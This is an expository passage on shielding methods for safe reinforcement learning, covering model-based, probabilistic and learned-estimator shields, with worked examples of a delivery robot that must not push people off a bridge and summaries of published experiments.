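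Projection also tends to place the robot at the limit of what the shield allows, because the permitted action nearest to a forbidden one lies on the edge of the permitted set, as the speed of exactly 0.2 did above. If that edge is even slightly wrong, the projected action may be one the shield should have rejected, whereas a full stop would have left some margin.

At every step, the shield has to work out which actions are permitted, then solve an optimisation problem to find the nearest one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites a post-shield by Kochdumper and colleagues that does this for machines with nonlinear dynamics, using geometric shapes called zonotopes. It also cites work by Brorholt and colleagues based on discretisation, which divides continuous quantities into a finite number of cells. If the designer divides the actions themselves this way, for instance into eight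 directions and three speeds, the robot has 24 actions and can rank them again.

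## Judging actions with a model of the environment

Whether it acts before or after the agent, a shield has to determine which actions are permitted in the current state. For the rule against pushing, checking the current state is enough, because "idle" is always permitted and no action can trap the robot.

The shield has to look more than one step ahead if the robot can't stop at once. Suppose a heavy load makes the robot roll on for one more tile after each move, and there is one free tile between it and a person on the bridge. "Down" takes the robot only onto the free tile, but in the next step it rolls into the person whatever it does. A shield that looked only one step ahead would permit "down" and then have no safe action left to permit. To block "down" in time, the shield needs a model of the environment, which describes what can follow from each action.

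### The environment as an opponent

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* derives the set of permitted actions from two automata, which are abstract machines that change state with each input they read. The safety automaton represents the rule. Its states store what the shield has to remember from earlier steps, and it enters an error state when a violation occurs. The second automaton, called the abstraction, represents the environment and specifies which observations can follow which actions. It can omit everything irrelevant to the rule, but it must allow for anything the real environment can do.

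Together, the two automata form a two-player game. In each round, the agent picks an action and the environment picks one of the outcomes that the abstraction allows. The agent wins if the game never reaches an error state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case, but it doesn't imply that the people on the bridge are trying to make the agent fail.

The algorithm solves the game backwards. It starts with a set D that contains only the unsafe states. It then adds every state in which, for each action of the agent, at least one outcome leads into D. It repeats this step until there is nothing left to add, at which point D has reached a fixed point. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls the added states dangerous, because nothing bad has happened yet but the environment can now force it. All remaining states form the winning region W, from which the agent can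 avoid the unsafe states forever. The shield permits the actions that cannot lead out of this region:

σ_pre(s) = { a : next(s, a, e) is in W for every outcome e }

Here next(s, a, e) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s and the environment responds with outcome e. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

Every state in the winning region W has at least one permitted action. If every action in a state s had an outcome leading into D, the algorithm would have added s to D, so s would not be in W. A permitted action always leads to a state in W, where the same argument applies, so an agent that starts in W can stay there forever. If it starts outside W, no shield can guarantee its safety.

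The shield also blocks no more than necessary. For every blocked action, the 2017 paper constructs an environment that fits the abstraction and in which the action would create some chance of a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. The shield can't rule that environment out. But if the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won for the agent and the shield's protection ends.

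### A tank that must not overflow

The paper illustrates the method with the water tank mentioned earlier, whose inflow valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent controls the valve and tries to save heating energy, but doesn't know how energy use depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second.

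The shield forbids opening the valve above level 93. The algorithm finds this limit by working backwards from an overflow, counting the water in whole litres and treating levels 1 to 99 as safe. If the level is 98 or 99 and the valve has to stay open for at least one more second, then in the worst case 2 litres flow in, none flow out, and the level rises to at least 100. The algorithm adds these states to D in the first round. In the second round, it adds the states in which the level is 96 or 97 and the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, because the level can reach 98 or 99 with one second still to go.

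If the agent opens the valve at level 94, the level may be 96 a second later with two seconds left to wait, and that state is in D. Opening at 93 leads to at most 95, then 97, then 99, when the agent can close the valve again:

93 + 3 × 2 = 99

The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the tank. After the agent closes the valve, the level can drop by 1 litre per second for three seconds, so the agent may close it only at level 4 or above.

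Whenever the valve is free to move, these limits leave at least one option:

| Level | Valve currently closed | Level | Valve currently open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | must open | 1–3 | must stay open |
| 2–93 | either | 4–97 | either |
| 94–99 | must stay closed | 98–99 | must close |

The full game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Because the shield guarantees safety in the worst case, it also blocks some actions that would have been harmless. At level 94, it forbids opening the valve even when someone is running a bath and the tank would not come close to overflowing.

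### From worst cases to probabilities

On the bridge, this caution could halt deliveries. If anyone on the shore might step onto the bridge at any moment, a robot that can't stop at once might have to wait until the shore is empty, however unlikely it is that anyone will step in front of it. In other environments, there is no winning region because every action carries a small chance of an accident.

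A probabilistic shield uses the transition probabilities of the MDP instead of worst cases. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation within the next h steps if the agent takes this action and then behaves as safely as possible. For a state in which no violation has occurred, this gives

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′

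risk(s, h) = min risk(s, a, h), taken over all actions a

Unsafe states have risk 1, and all other states have risk 0 when no steps are left. The calculation starts there and works up to the chosen horizon h.

Using the minimum makes the calculation independent of the agent's policy, which may still be changing. It also makes the calculation optimistic, since an agent trying to complete its delivery won't always take the safest action. The alternative is to assume the worst possible behaviour afterwards, but this can leave the agent with no permitted action.

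The horizon h is finite because even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain if the agent runs long enough, which would make every action look equally dangerous. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests choosing h to match the length of the mission, the battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

Suppose the bridge is icy and slopes downwards, and a person is standing still on its third tile. When the robot tries to stay put or move up on the ice, it slides one tile down with probability 0.1. Moving down always works, and the robot never slides on the shore.

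With one step left, only the second bridge tile has any risk. The robot's best action there is "up", which fails and pushes the person with probability 0.1. With two steps left, the first tile has a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because the robot would have to slide twice. With three steps left, "idle" on the first tile has a risk of

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019

The shield can then compare each risk with a fixed number, the risk threshold θ, and permit the action if the risk is no higher. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare it with the risk of the safest available action. Their shield permits action a if

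δ · risk(s, a, h) ≤ risk(s, h)

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5 it permits anything up to twice as risky as the safest action. For the icy bridge and a horizon of three steps, the two rules give these results:

| Robot's position | Action | Risk | θ = 0.05 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shore | idle | 0 | permitted | permitted |
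| Shore | down | 0.01 | permitted | blocked |
| First bridge tile | up | 0.01 | permitted | permitted |
| First bridge tile | idle | 0.019 | permitted | permitted |
| First bridge tile | down | 0.1 | blocked | blocked |
| Second bridge tile | up | 0.109 | blocked | permitted |
| Second bridge tile | idle | 0.19 | blocked | permitted |
| Second bridge tile | down | 1 | blocked | blocked |

On the second tile, the absolute threshold blocks every action, so the shield needs a fallback. This problem led Jansen and colleagues to the relative threshold, which always permits the safest action. But on that tile it also permits idling, at a risk of 0.19, while on the shore it blocks stepping onto the ice, at a risk of 0.01. The safest action on the shore has a risk of 0, and twice 0 is still 0. The relative threshold therefore permits more risk when the robot is already in danger than when it is safe.

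Cano Córdoba's relative threshold, described earlier, works differently because it compares probabilities of staying safe. With a factor of 0.6, it would permit every action in the table except the push. Two shields that both use a "relative threshold" can therefore give different results in most of the interesting cases.

Jansen and colleagues also let the shield lower δ while the agent is making no progress and restore it afterwards. This is reasonable for an agent stuck in a game but poorly suited to a moral constraint. On the bridge, the shield would protect a person less because they were standing in the agent's way.

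They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They first learned how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. In one maze, leaving the dots out of the model reduced the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². They then calculated the risk of each state separately, looking ten steps ahead and considering one ghost at a time. Even with these simplifications, the calculation for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

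With one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to foresee being surrounded. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may also have contributed. For a robot between two people on an icy bridge, the risk from the person in front would be calculated assuming the robot moves back, and the risk from the person behind assuming it moves forward. The robot can't do both, so the combined estimate would be too low.

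### A drone in the wind

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect of an absolute threshold in a second experiment with its delivery drone, which now has to avoid buildings while flying in wind. Each cell of the grid has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% probability of displacing the drone. Three agents learned with shields that looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05, and a fourth learned without a shield.

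Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training. The unshielded drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, the drone also flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew around them, which took longest and lowered its final reward. The drone learned faster and earned a higher reward with the two shields that tolerated some risk than with the strictest shield or no shield.

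This result comes from a single map, and how much a small tolerance helps will depend on how long the safe detour is. For a moral constraint, any tolerance at all may be unacceptable. With a threshold of 0.03, the shield may let the robot take an action that has a 3% chance of pushing someone into the water. Accepting that risk is a different kind of decision from accepting a 3% chance of damaging a drone, and a higher average reward isn't enough to decide whether the risk to a person is acceptable.

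### Computing verdicts during operation

All the shields described so far calculate their verdicts before the agent starts. They need a verdict for every combination of state and action, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of moving people, although the robot will never encounter most of them. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, proposed calculating verdicts while the agent runs.

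The method works because many agents don't have a real decision to make at every step. A service robot in a corridor only has to choose a direction at the end. As soon as it enters the corridor, the shield builds a small MDP of the near future, which includes the possible movements of other agents during the journey and for a set number of steps after it. The shield calculates the risk of each option at the next junction and blocks the risky ones by the time the robot arrives. A delivery robot that needs eight steps along the shore to reach the bridge could use that time to work out whether crossing will be safe.

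Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) describe the limits of this approach in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. They can't bound the computation time, so the robot may reach its next decision before the shield has finished, and it must then be able to wait. If the agent has to decide at every step, the shield has almost no time to calculate, and the small MDPs become large. The horizon should also be longer than the distance between neighbouring junctions, or the robot may enter a corridor that leads only to risky options.

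Another difficulty is that the early verdict is an average over everything that may happen on the way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will be on the bridge when the robot arrives, and that crossing would then certainly push them. The shield calculates a risk of 0.1 for crossing, but if the robot arrives and the bridge is occupied, the true risk is 1. As an optimisation, Könighofer and colleagues recalculate the risks when another agent makes a decision, if there is enough time. To enforce the rule against pushing, the shield would have to check the actual state just before the robot crosses.

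### Limiting the risk of a whole run

A threshold applies to each action separately, so the risks the shield permits can add up over many steps. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead sets a limit p on the probability that the agent ever reaches an unsafe state. The method assumes that the safety dynamics, the part of the MDP that matters for safety, are known.

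The method first calculates an upper bound β(s) on the lowest achievable risk from each state, with no limit on the number of steps. Repeating the equations above for increasingly long horizons gives values that approach the true risk from below. On the first tile of the icy bridge, for example, they rise from 0.01 to about 0.011. Stopping early would underestimate the risk, so the method uses an algorithm that also approaches the true value from above.

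The method then adds a number q to the state, which the paper calls the safety level and which works like a risk allowance. It starts at p. With each action, the agent also chooses how to distribute its allowance over the possible next states, subject to two conditions:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q(s)

q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

The first condition prevents the agent from increasing its allowance on average. The second ensures that it always has enough left to continue as safely as possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that an agent that meets both conditions reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p.

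Suppose the robot stands on the shore of the icy bridge with an allowance of p = 0.015. The first tile requires 0.011, so the robot may step onto it. The second tile requires 0.11, which rules out "down". If the robot goes back up, it has a 0.1 chance of sliding onto the second tile, so it must reserve 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011. The remaining 0.004 is divided by the 0.9 probability of reaching the shore, which gives an allowance of about 0.0045 there. This is less than the 0.011 the robot needs to step onto the ice again. An ordinary threshold of 0.05 would let it step back onto the ice any number of times.

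The method also allows random choices, because the first condition applies only to the average. The robot could still step onto the ice with probability of about 0.4, as long as it gives up its remaining allowance if it stays on the shore.

In the experiments, the shielded agents stayed within their limits during and after training, including in a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. But the shield enlarges the set of states and actions, which can slow learning. The agent must also learn to manage its allowance, so an engineer can't simply add this shield to a finished policy, as they could with an ordinary post-shield. If the safety dynamics are unknown at the start, violations can still occur while the designer collects data to estimate them.

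### Explaining a verdict

A person who sees the robot stop in front of the bridge may want to know why. A shield stored as a table lists only the permitted actions for each state. Rieder and colleagues supplement the table with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, such as whether the nearest obstacle is less than five metres away.

The first tree sorts states into four categories. In a safe state, all actions are within the threshold. In a critical state, only some are. In a dangerous state, no action is within the threshold, but no violation has occurred yet. In an unsafe state, a violation has occurred. With a threshold of 0.05 and a horizon of three steps, the shore at the icy bridge is safe, the first tile is critical and the second is dangerous. Once the person is in the water, the state is unsafe.

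For critical and dangerous states, a second tree shows which actions the shield permits. If the user asks why the shield blocked an action, the program produces an execution tree, which shows enough possible accidents for their combined probability to exceed the threshold. For "down" on the first tile, one is enough. The robot moves to the second tile, tries to go back up, slides and pushes the person, which has a probability of 0.1. In one published example, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes and may slip with every move. The shield blocks a move north because the listed accidents have a combined probability of 0.08, above the threshold of 0.075.

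The trees are much smaller than the tables. In a driving simulation with three lanes and variable speed, the table had 232,216 entries, while a single decision tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. When the tree was split into levels, the first-level tree had 57 nodes and the second-level trees had about 45 on average. Most of the reduction came from using a tree instead of a table, and splitting it into levels helped mainly in the more complicated scenarios. In a simulation of a taxiing aircraft, a single tree had 37 nodes and the first-level tree alone had 33.

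The trees also rely on well-chosen questions. Users can supply these, for instance by defining the distance to the nearest hole, and Rieder and colleagues plan to automate this step. They measured explainability by the number of nodes and have not yet tested whether people understand the explanations.

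## Judging actions with a learned risk estimator

Without a model of the environment, a shield can't calculate what may follow from an action. A designer can instead train a risk estimator, usually a neural network, on examples of actions and their consequences. The estimator takes a state and an action and returns a score C(s, a) for how likely the action is to violate the constraint. The shield permits every action whose score doesn't exceed the risk threshold θ:

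σ_pre(s) = { a : C(s, a) ≤ θ }

A post-shield can filter a preference list with the estimator's verdicts as it would with verdicts from a model. The estimator's verdicts are less reliable because it generalises from its examples and can be wrong about any state outside them. The examples must also include violations, so violations such as someone falling off a bridge have to occur first, even if only in a simulator.

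### The bridge-guarding network

The shield in Dargasz's simulation relies on an estimator called the bridge-guarding network. It is a contextual bandit, which observes a situation, picks one action and receives one reward, with no later steps to consider. Dargasz trained it as an adversary to find the action most likely to push someone into the water.

In each training episode, the simulator puts the robot and the people at random positions and the network picks an action. The episode ends after this one step. Dargasz ran 30,000 such episodes. If a push earns the adversary 1 and anything else earns 0, which fits the published scores, the correction after each episode is

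C(s, a) ← C(s, a) + α [ r − C(s, a) ]

This is the Q-learning formula without the term for future rewards. An action's score approaches 1 if it always pushes someone and 0.5 if it does so half the time.

An adversary is useful because it looks for collisions. A robot delivering packages would produce few examples of them, especially once it had learned to avoid people. After training, the delivery robot sends the shield its preference list, and the shield executes the highest-ranked action with a score of at most 0.8.

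In an appendix, Dargasz lists the network's scores for states in which one action exceeds the threshold. Three of these states show how well it works and where it is weakest:

| Robot | Person on the bridge | Second person | Score of the push | Highest other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern shore | Directly below the robot | Off the map | 0.998 ("down") | 0.020 |
| Southern shore | Directly above the robot | Off the map | 1.005 ("up") | 0.061 |
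| Southern shore | Directly above the robot | Next to the robot | 0.813 ("up") | 0.046 |

In the listed states, the shield blocks "down" when the robot is directly above a person on the bridge and "up" when it is directly below one. It allows the other five actions. The estimator's scores range from about −0.07 to 1.01, so they can't be probabilities, but there is a wide gap between the scores for pushes and those for harmless actions.

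The last row is less reassuring because the second person's position lowers the score from 1.005 to 0.813, even though it has no effect on whether the robot pushes the first person. The correct score is 1 in both cases, since every collision in the basic bridge environment pushes the person off. With a threshold of 0.85, the shield would have permitted this push and two others on the list. Any threshold between 0.07 and 0.81 gives the same verdicts on the listed states, so the chosen value of 0.8 is at the edge of the workable range. A threshold of 0.4 would have left a margin on both sides.

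The list also can't reveal a push that the network scored too low, because it includes a state only if some action's score exceeds 0.8. Dargasz reports that the actions above the threshold are exactly those that take the robot onto an occupied bridge tile. This is consistent with the 1,000 test episodes, in which the robot pushed people only when it prioritised a rescue.

The threshold also relies on every collision pushing someone. If a collision pushed someone only half the time, a perfectly trained network would score it at 0.5, and the shield would let the robot walk into people.

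### Two assumptions and a choice of labels

Dargasz calls the shield highly prototypical because it rests on two assumptions. One is that each state has at most one forbidden action. This limit comes mainly from the training method, since the threshold could block several actions at once. If the robot is on the bridge between two people, and the adversary has already learned that "down" earns the reward, trying "up" would earn it nothing more, so the score of "up" may stay at its initial value. A designer who expects such a state could train the network on randomly chosen actions, so that it learns about all six.

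The other assumption is that the robot doesn't need to look ahead, but the heavily loaded robot does, because it rolls on for one more tile after each move. When "down" takes it onto the last free tile in front of a person, the training episode ends before it rolls into them, so the network learns that "down" is harmless. Dargasz defends the assumption for the basic environment, where the robot can stop at once and so may move right up to people.

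The shield's behaviour depends on the labels as much as on the network. Dargasz labelled only actual pushes as violations, so the shield allows the robot to enter the bridge while somebody is on it. A simulated moral judge in the same project applied a stricter rule, which required the robot to stay off an occupied bridge, so it flagged behaviour that the shield had correctly permitted under its labels. More training wouldn't have resolved this disagreement, because the network had learned the rule in its labels.

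### Combining value and risk

Once an agent has a value and a risk score for every action, the designer has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the robot has these three options:

| Action | Value | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| down | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| right | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| idle | 0.70 | 0.02 |

A list-filtering shield orders the actions by value and executes the first one whose estimated risk is within the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it rejects "down" and executes "right". Only the order of the values matters. If the package were worth ten times as much, the values would be 9, 8 and 7, and the shield would still execute "right". A designer who considers a 0.30 risk of pushing someone unacceptable has to lower the threshold. At 0.1, the shield executes "idle".

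Choosing the action with the lowest risk also selects "idle", whatever the package is worth. This makes sense as a fallback when every action is too dangerous. As a general rule, it prevents the robot from working, because the robot would give up any amount of progress for the smallest reduction in risk. The robot would also react to noise in the scores. In the first state of the earlier table, the network scores "left" at −0.023, "idle" at 0.010, "up" at 0.013, "right" at 0.017 and "pull out" at 0.020. All five actions are harmless, so these differences are meaningless, but a robot that minimised the score would always go left in that state.

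A designer can also subtract the risk, multiplied by a weight λ, from the value:

| Action | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| down | −0.05 | 0.805 |
| right | 0.50 | 0.770 |
| idle | 0.68 | 0.698 |

With a weight of 1 the robot idles, while with a weight of 0.1 it goes down and almost certainly pushes the person. It chooses "right" only for weights between about 0.15 and 0.36. Using a fixed weight has the same weakness as a penalty in the reward, because a valuable enough delivery outweighs it. With values of 9, 8 and 7, the robot goes down even with a weight of 1.

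Hendrycks and colleagues used a related rule in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), a benchmark of 25 text adventure games with moral annotations. A language model trained on everyday moral judgements scored the agent's candidate actions. If the score exceeded a threshold, the agent subtracted a fixed amount from the action's Q-value:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if C(s, a) > θ, and Q(s, a) otherwise

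They called this policy shaping because the penalty changes how the agent chooses actions without changing the game's reward. In the bridge example with a threshold of 0.8, only "down" is penalized. Subtracting 0.05 reduces its value to 0.85, which is still the highest. Subtracting 0.2 reduces it to 0.70, and the robot chooses "right" instead.

If the penalty is larger than any possible difference between Q-values, policy shaping works like a filter as long as at least one action is within the threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, the penalty lowers all their Q-values equally, and the agent takes the same action it would have taken without the penalty. A shield would use its fallback action instead. Later work on the benchmark moved closer to shielding. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), Ammanabrolu and colleagues used specially trained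 language models to restrict the set of actions from which the agent chooses.

### When the estimator is wrong

A risk estimator can miss a forbidden action or raise a false alarm about a permitted one. Misses are more dangerous for a list-filtering shield than the miss rate suggests, because a single forbidden action that slips through ends the search. If each forbidden action slips through with probability p and m of them stand above the first permitted action, the chance that the shield executes a forbidden one is

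1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.02 and m = 5, this is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%. A pre-shield with the same estimator and a greedy agent does no better, because the agent would pick the most valuable of the actions the estimator wrongly allowed.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent, which they often aren't. If a camera misses the person on the bridge, the scores of all the dangerous actions may drop together. If all five errors always occur together, the probability of at least one error is still 2%. However the errors are related, that probability can't exceed 5 × 0.02 = 10%. The rule against pushing usually forbids only one action, in which case the probability is 2%.

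A trained network gives the same answer every time it receives the same input. A shield with a 2% miss rate may therefore work in 98 out of 100 kinds of situation and fail every time in the other two, rather than having a 2% chance of letting the robot push someone in each encounter. If the robot's usual route leads through one of those two situations, the shield will fail there every time.

False alarms also persist. If the network wrongly scores "down" at 0.9 when the bridge is empty, a robot with no other route will stand in front of the bridge indefinitely. Lowering the threshold catches more pushes but causes more false alarms. When violations are rare, even a good estimator raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 checked actions would push someone, and the shield misses 2% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It blocks about 10 pushes and about 50 harmless actions, so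 only about one intervention in six is justified.

An estimator is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. About 30% of the actions it scores at 0.3 should lead to a violation. A designer can check this by running many of these actions in a simulator and counting how many push someone. If 60% do, a threshold of 0.3 allows actions with twice the intended risk. Replacing each score with its observed frequency corrects this, but it can't separate a push from a harmless action if both have the same score.

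A filter can work without calibration. The bridge-guarding network's scores aren't probabilities, but the shield blocks the right actions because the scores fall on the correct side of the threshold. Calibration matters much more for rules that use the size of the score, such as subtracting weighted risk. It is also hard to verify at low risks, where it matters most. Among 1,000 actions that each have a true risk of 0.001, a designer should expect one push on average, but will often see none or two.

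A risk estimator that is well calibrated on its training data may still be poorly calibrated on states unlike that data. For example, a network trained on people walking across the bridge may give a meaningless score for someone lying on it, and the score alone doesn't show that it is unreliable. A common precaution is to train several networks separately and block an action when their scores differ widely, though this fails if they all make the same mistake.

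### Safety critics

Removing the assumption that the robot needn't look ahead requires an estimator of long-run risk. Dargasz suggests a safety critic, a learned component that typically trains alongside the policy on the same experience, with violations recorded as costs. One way to train it is to put the future back into the formula:

C(s, a) ← C(s, a) + α [ c + γ · C(s′, a′) − C(s, a) ]

Here c is 1 if the step pushed someone and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. For the loaded robot, the critic first learns that the free tile in front of the person leads to a push, so the scores of actions there approach 1. The score of the "down" action that led onto this tile then rises towards γ, which is 0.99. The shield can now block that action while the robot can still avoid the push.

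Two papers from 2020 developed the idea. In *Learning to Be Safe*, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a critic in a setting where failures were tolerable, then used it to restrict the agent in a new task. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, trained the critic to overestimate danger, so that it would miss fewer unsafe actions but flag more safe ones.

A critic of this kind estimates the risk of taking an action and then following the agent's current policy. If that policy is unsafe, every action can look dangerous, including the first step of a move back to safety. The alternative, which the model-based shields use, is to estimate the risk assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

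### ProSh and its risk budget

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) took the latter approach. Its algorithm, ProSh, works without a model and adds a risk budget to the state, much like the allowance in the earlier method for known dynamics. The budget is the expected cost the agent may still incur, with later costs discounted by a factor γ_c.

ProSh trains a main policy to earn reward and a backup policy to keep costs as low as possible. A backup critic estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. At every step, the shield works as follows:

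1. The main policy proposes a probability for each action and assigns each a share of the budget.
2. If a share is lower than the critic's estimate for that action, the shield raises it to the estimate.
3. The shield calculates the average share. If this fits the current budget, the proposal stands.
4. Otherwise, the shield mixes in the backup action with just enough probability to bring the average within the budget. If even the backup action costs too much, the shield executes it anyway.

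The mixing step produces an unusual kind of shield. Take the three actions from the earlier example, treat their risks as expected costs and ignore discounting. If the main policy proposes "down" with certainty and the budget is 0.10, the shield idles with probability

(0.95 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.02) ≈ 0.914

and goes down with the remaining probability of 0.086. The expected cost is 0.086 × 0.95 + 0.914 × 0.02 ≈ 0.10, exactly as the budget requires. But in about one case in twelve, the shield lets the robot take an action that will almost certainly push someone. An ordinary filter with a threshold of 0.8 would never execute it.

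Hamel-De le Court and colleagues chose this design because a constraint on the average can make random choices optimal. In their introductory example, a risky action has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1, a safe action has neither, and the average cost may not exceed 0.5. The best policy takes each action half the time, while a classic shield would forbid the risky one. ProSh's approach is clearly better for a limit on wear and tear. But a moral constraint against pushing people isn't usually a limit on the average, and the robot's good behaviour on other days doesn't benefit the person it pushes.

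The guarantee is also an average. If the agent starts with a budget x₀ that is large enough for the backup policy, its expected discounted cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ_c)

where Δ is the backup critic's largest error for any state and action. The bound holds during training, and with a perfect critic the extra term disappears. But the factor 1/(1 − γ_c) makes it very sensitive to small errors. With γ_c = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the extra term is 2. A robot with a budget of 0.1 pushes would then have a guarantee of no more than 2.1. To reduce the extra term to 0.05, the critic's error would have to stay below 0.00025 everywhere. The bridge-guarding network was off by 0.19 in one listed state, and it only had to predict a single step.

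Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with five other safe-learning algorithms on six simulated control tasks, using three training runs each. In two tasks, a running or hopping robot had to respect a speed limit, and ProSh stayed within its cost limit throughout training. In two others, a vehicle had to circle an area without leaving it, and ProSh stayed within its cost limit after a short initial period.

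The last two tasks, in which the vehicle had to reach a target while avoiding hazards, were harder. ProSh's average cost remained close to or below the limit, but individual runs could exceed it. PPO-Saute, which also tracks a remaining safety budget, was the only algorithm to stay safe in both tasks, but it earned almost no reward. Overall, ProSh offered the best compromise between reward and safety in most of the tasks. Because the limits allowed 10 units of cost in four tasks and 5 in the other two, the results show that ProSh can control average cost, but not whether it can prevent every violation.

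### Learning the model during training

Nobody can measure the backup critic's largest error while the agent is still learning. If the agent learns transition probabilities instead, it can at least count the observations that support each estimate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses these counts to recompute a shield during training.

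The designer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. On the icy bridge, the designer would know that the robot may slide down one tile but not how often this happens. The algorithm estimates the probabilities by counting transitions and passes them to a program that calculates the risk of each action. In the standard configuration, it repeats this every 1,000 episodes. The shield permits an action if some continuation stays safe over the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it permits the safest action and any that are almost as safe.

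A few observations don't determine a probability, so most versions of the algorithm estimate it with an interval. These intervals can shrink slowly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the robot can estimate its probability of sliding to within about 0.16, with 99% confidence, after 100 attempts to stand still on the ice. Narrowing this to 0.016 takes 10,000 attempts.

The shield can interpret an interval pessimistically or optimistically. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a pessimistic shield blocks the action and an optimistic one permits it. Pessimism seems right for a moral constraint, but it can prevent the agent from learning. At the start every interval is wide, so the shield may block a harmless action only because the agent has never tried it. The agent then can't collect the observations that would show the action is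 harmless.

Brorholt and colleagues solve this by letting the agent ignore the shield and pick any action at random with probability 0.05. For the bridge, this is unacceptable outside a simulator, because a robot above an occupied tile would occasionally move down at random and the shield would not stop it. However, restricting exploration to permitted actions kept the agent from finding better routes in two of the five test environments.

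In most of these environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. Its success depended on how far it looked ahead. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip into danger at each of 100 steps. In the gravity environment, it collects rewards near a well that may pull it in. After training, the policies had these average rewards and shares of unsafe episodes:

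| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a shield with a 75-step horizon was no safer than no shield. When the agent chose a road, the risk of the dangerous road within that horizon was below the limit, and the agent could not switch roads afterwards. In the gravity environment, an unshielded agent ended up in danger in 99.2% of episodes. The shortest horizon roughly halved this share. Longer horizons reduced it much further, but the agent earned less reward as the horizon grew.

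Pessimism didn't always make the agent safer, because a shield that blocks actions whose risk is uncertain favours familiar risks over unfamiliar ones. In a simulation of two aircraft, the agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often, which narrowed the risk intervals along it. Less familiar routes looked riskier, so the shield later kept the agent on the first one, although a safer alternative may have existed.

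### Gaussian processes and a backup policy

Counting transitions works only if the robot meets the same states repeatedly, which it won't if its position and speed are continuous. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, replace the counts with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state together with a margin of uncertainty. The margin is narrow near earlier observations and widens away from them, so it can be used to detect unfamiliar states, which an ordinary network's predictions can't.

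The designer must supply a backup policy and a region of states in which this policy is certain to keep the system forever. Suppose the robot needs some distance to stop. Its backup policy brakes, and the region contains states in which it is nearly at rest and far enough from anyone. When the robot proposes to speed up towards an occupied bridge, the shield does the following:

1. It predicts where the robot will be after the proposed action, including the margin of uncertainty.
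2. It predicts where the robot will be after each of the next N steps if the backup policy takes over.
3. If every predicted area is free of people and the last one lies entirely within the region, it executes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, it brakes now.

So the robot may go anywhere from which it can still recover, even far outside the region. The shield is a post-shield that receives one proposed action and uses the backup policy if it rejects that action. It could also test a list of actions in order of preference, but each action would need a new chain of predictions.

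Goodall and Belardinelli calculate the uncertainty directly, treating each prediction as a normal distribution, because estimating the risk of rare accidents by simulation would take far too many runs per decision. They prove a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, which holds if this approximation is accurate, the system responds smoothly to small changes, and the Gaussian process is well calibrated. The agent improves its policy on short runs simulated by the Gaussian process, so it can try dangerous actions without carrying them out.

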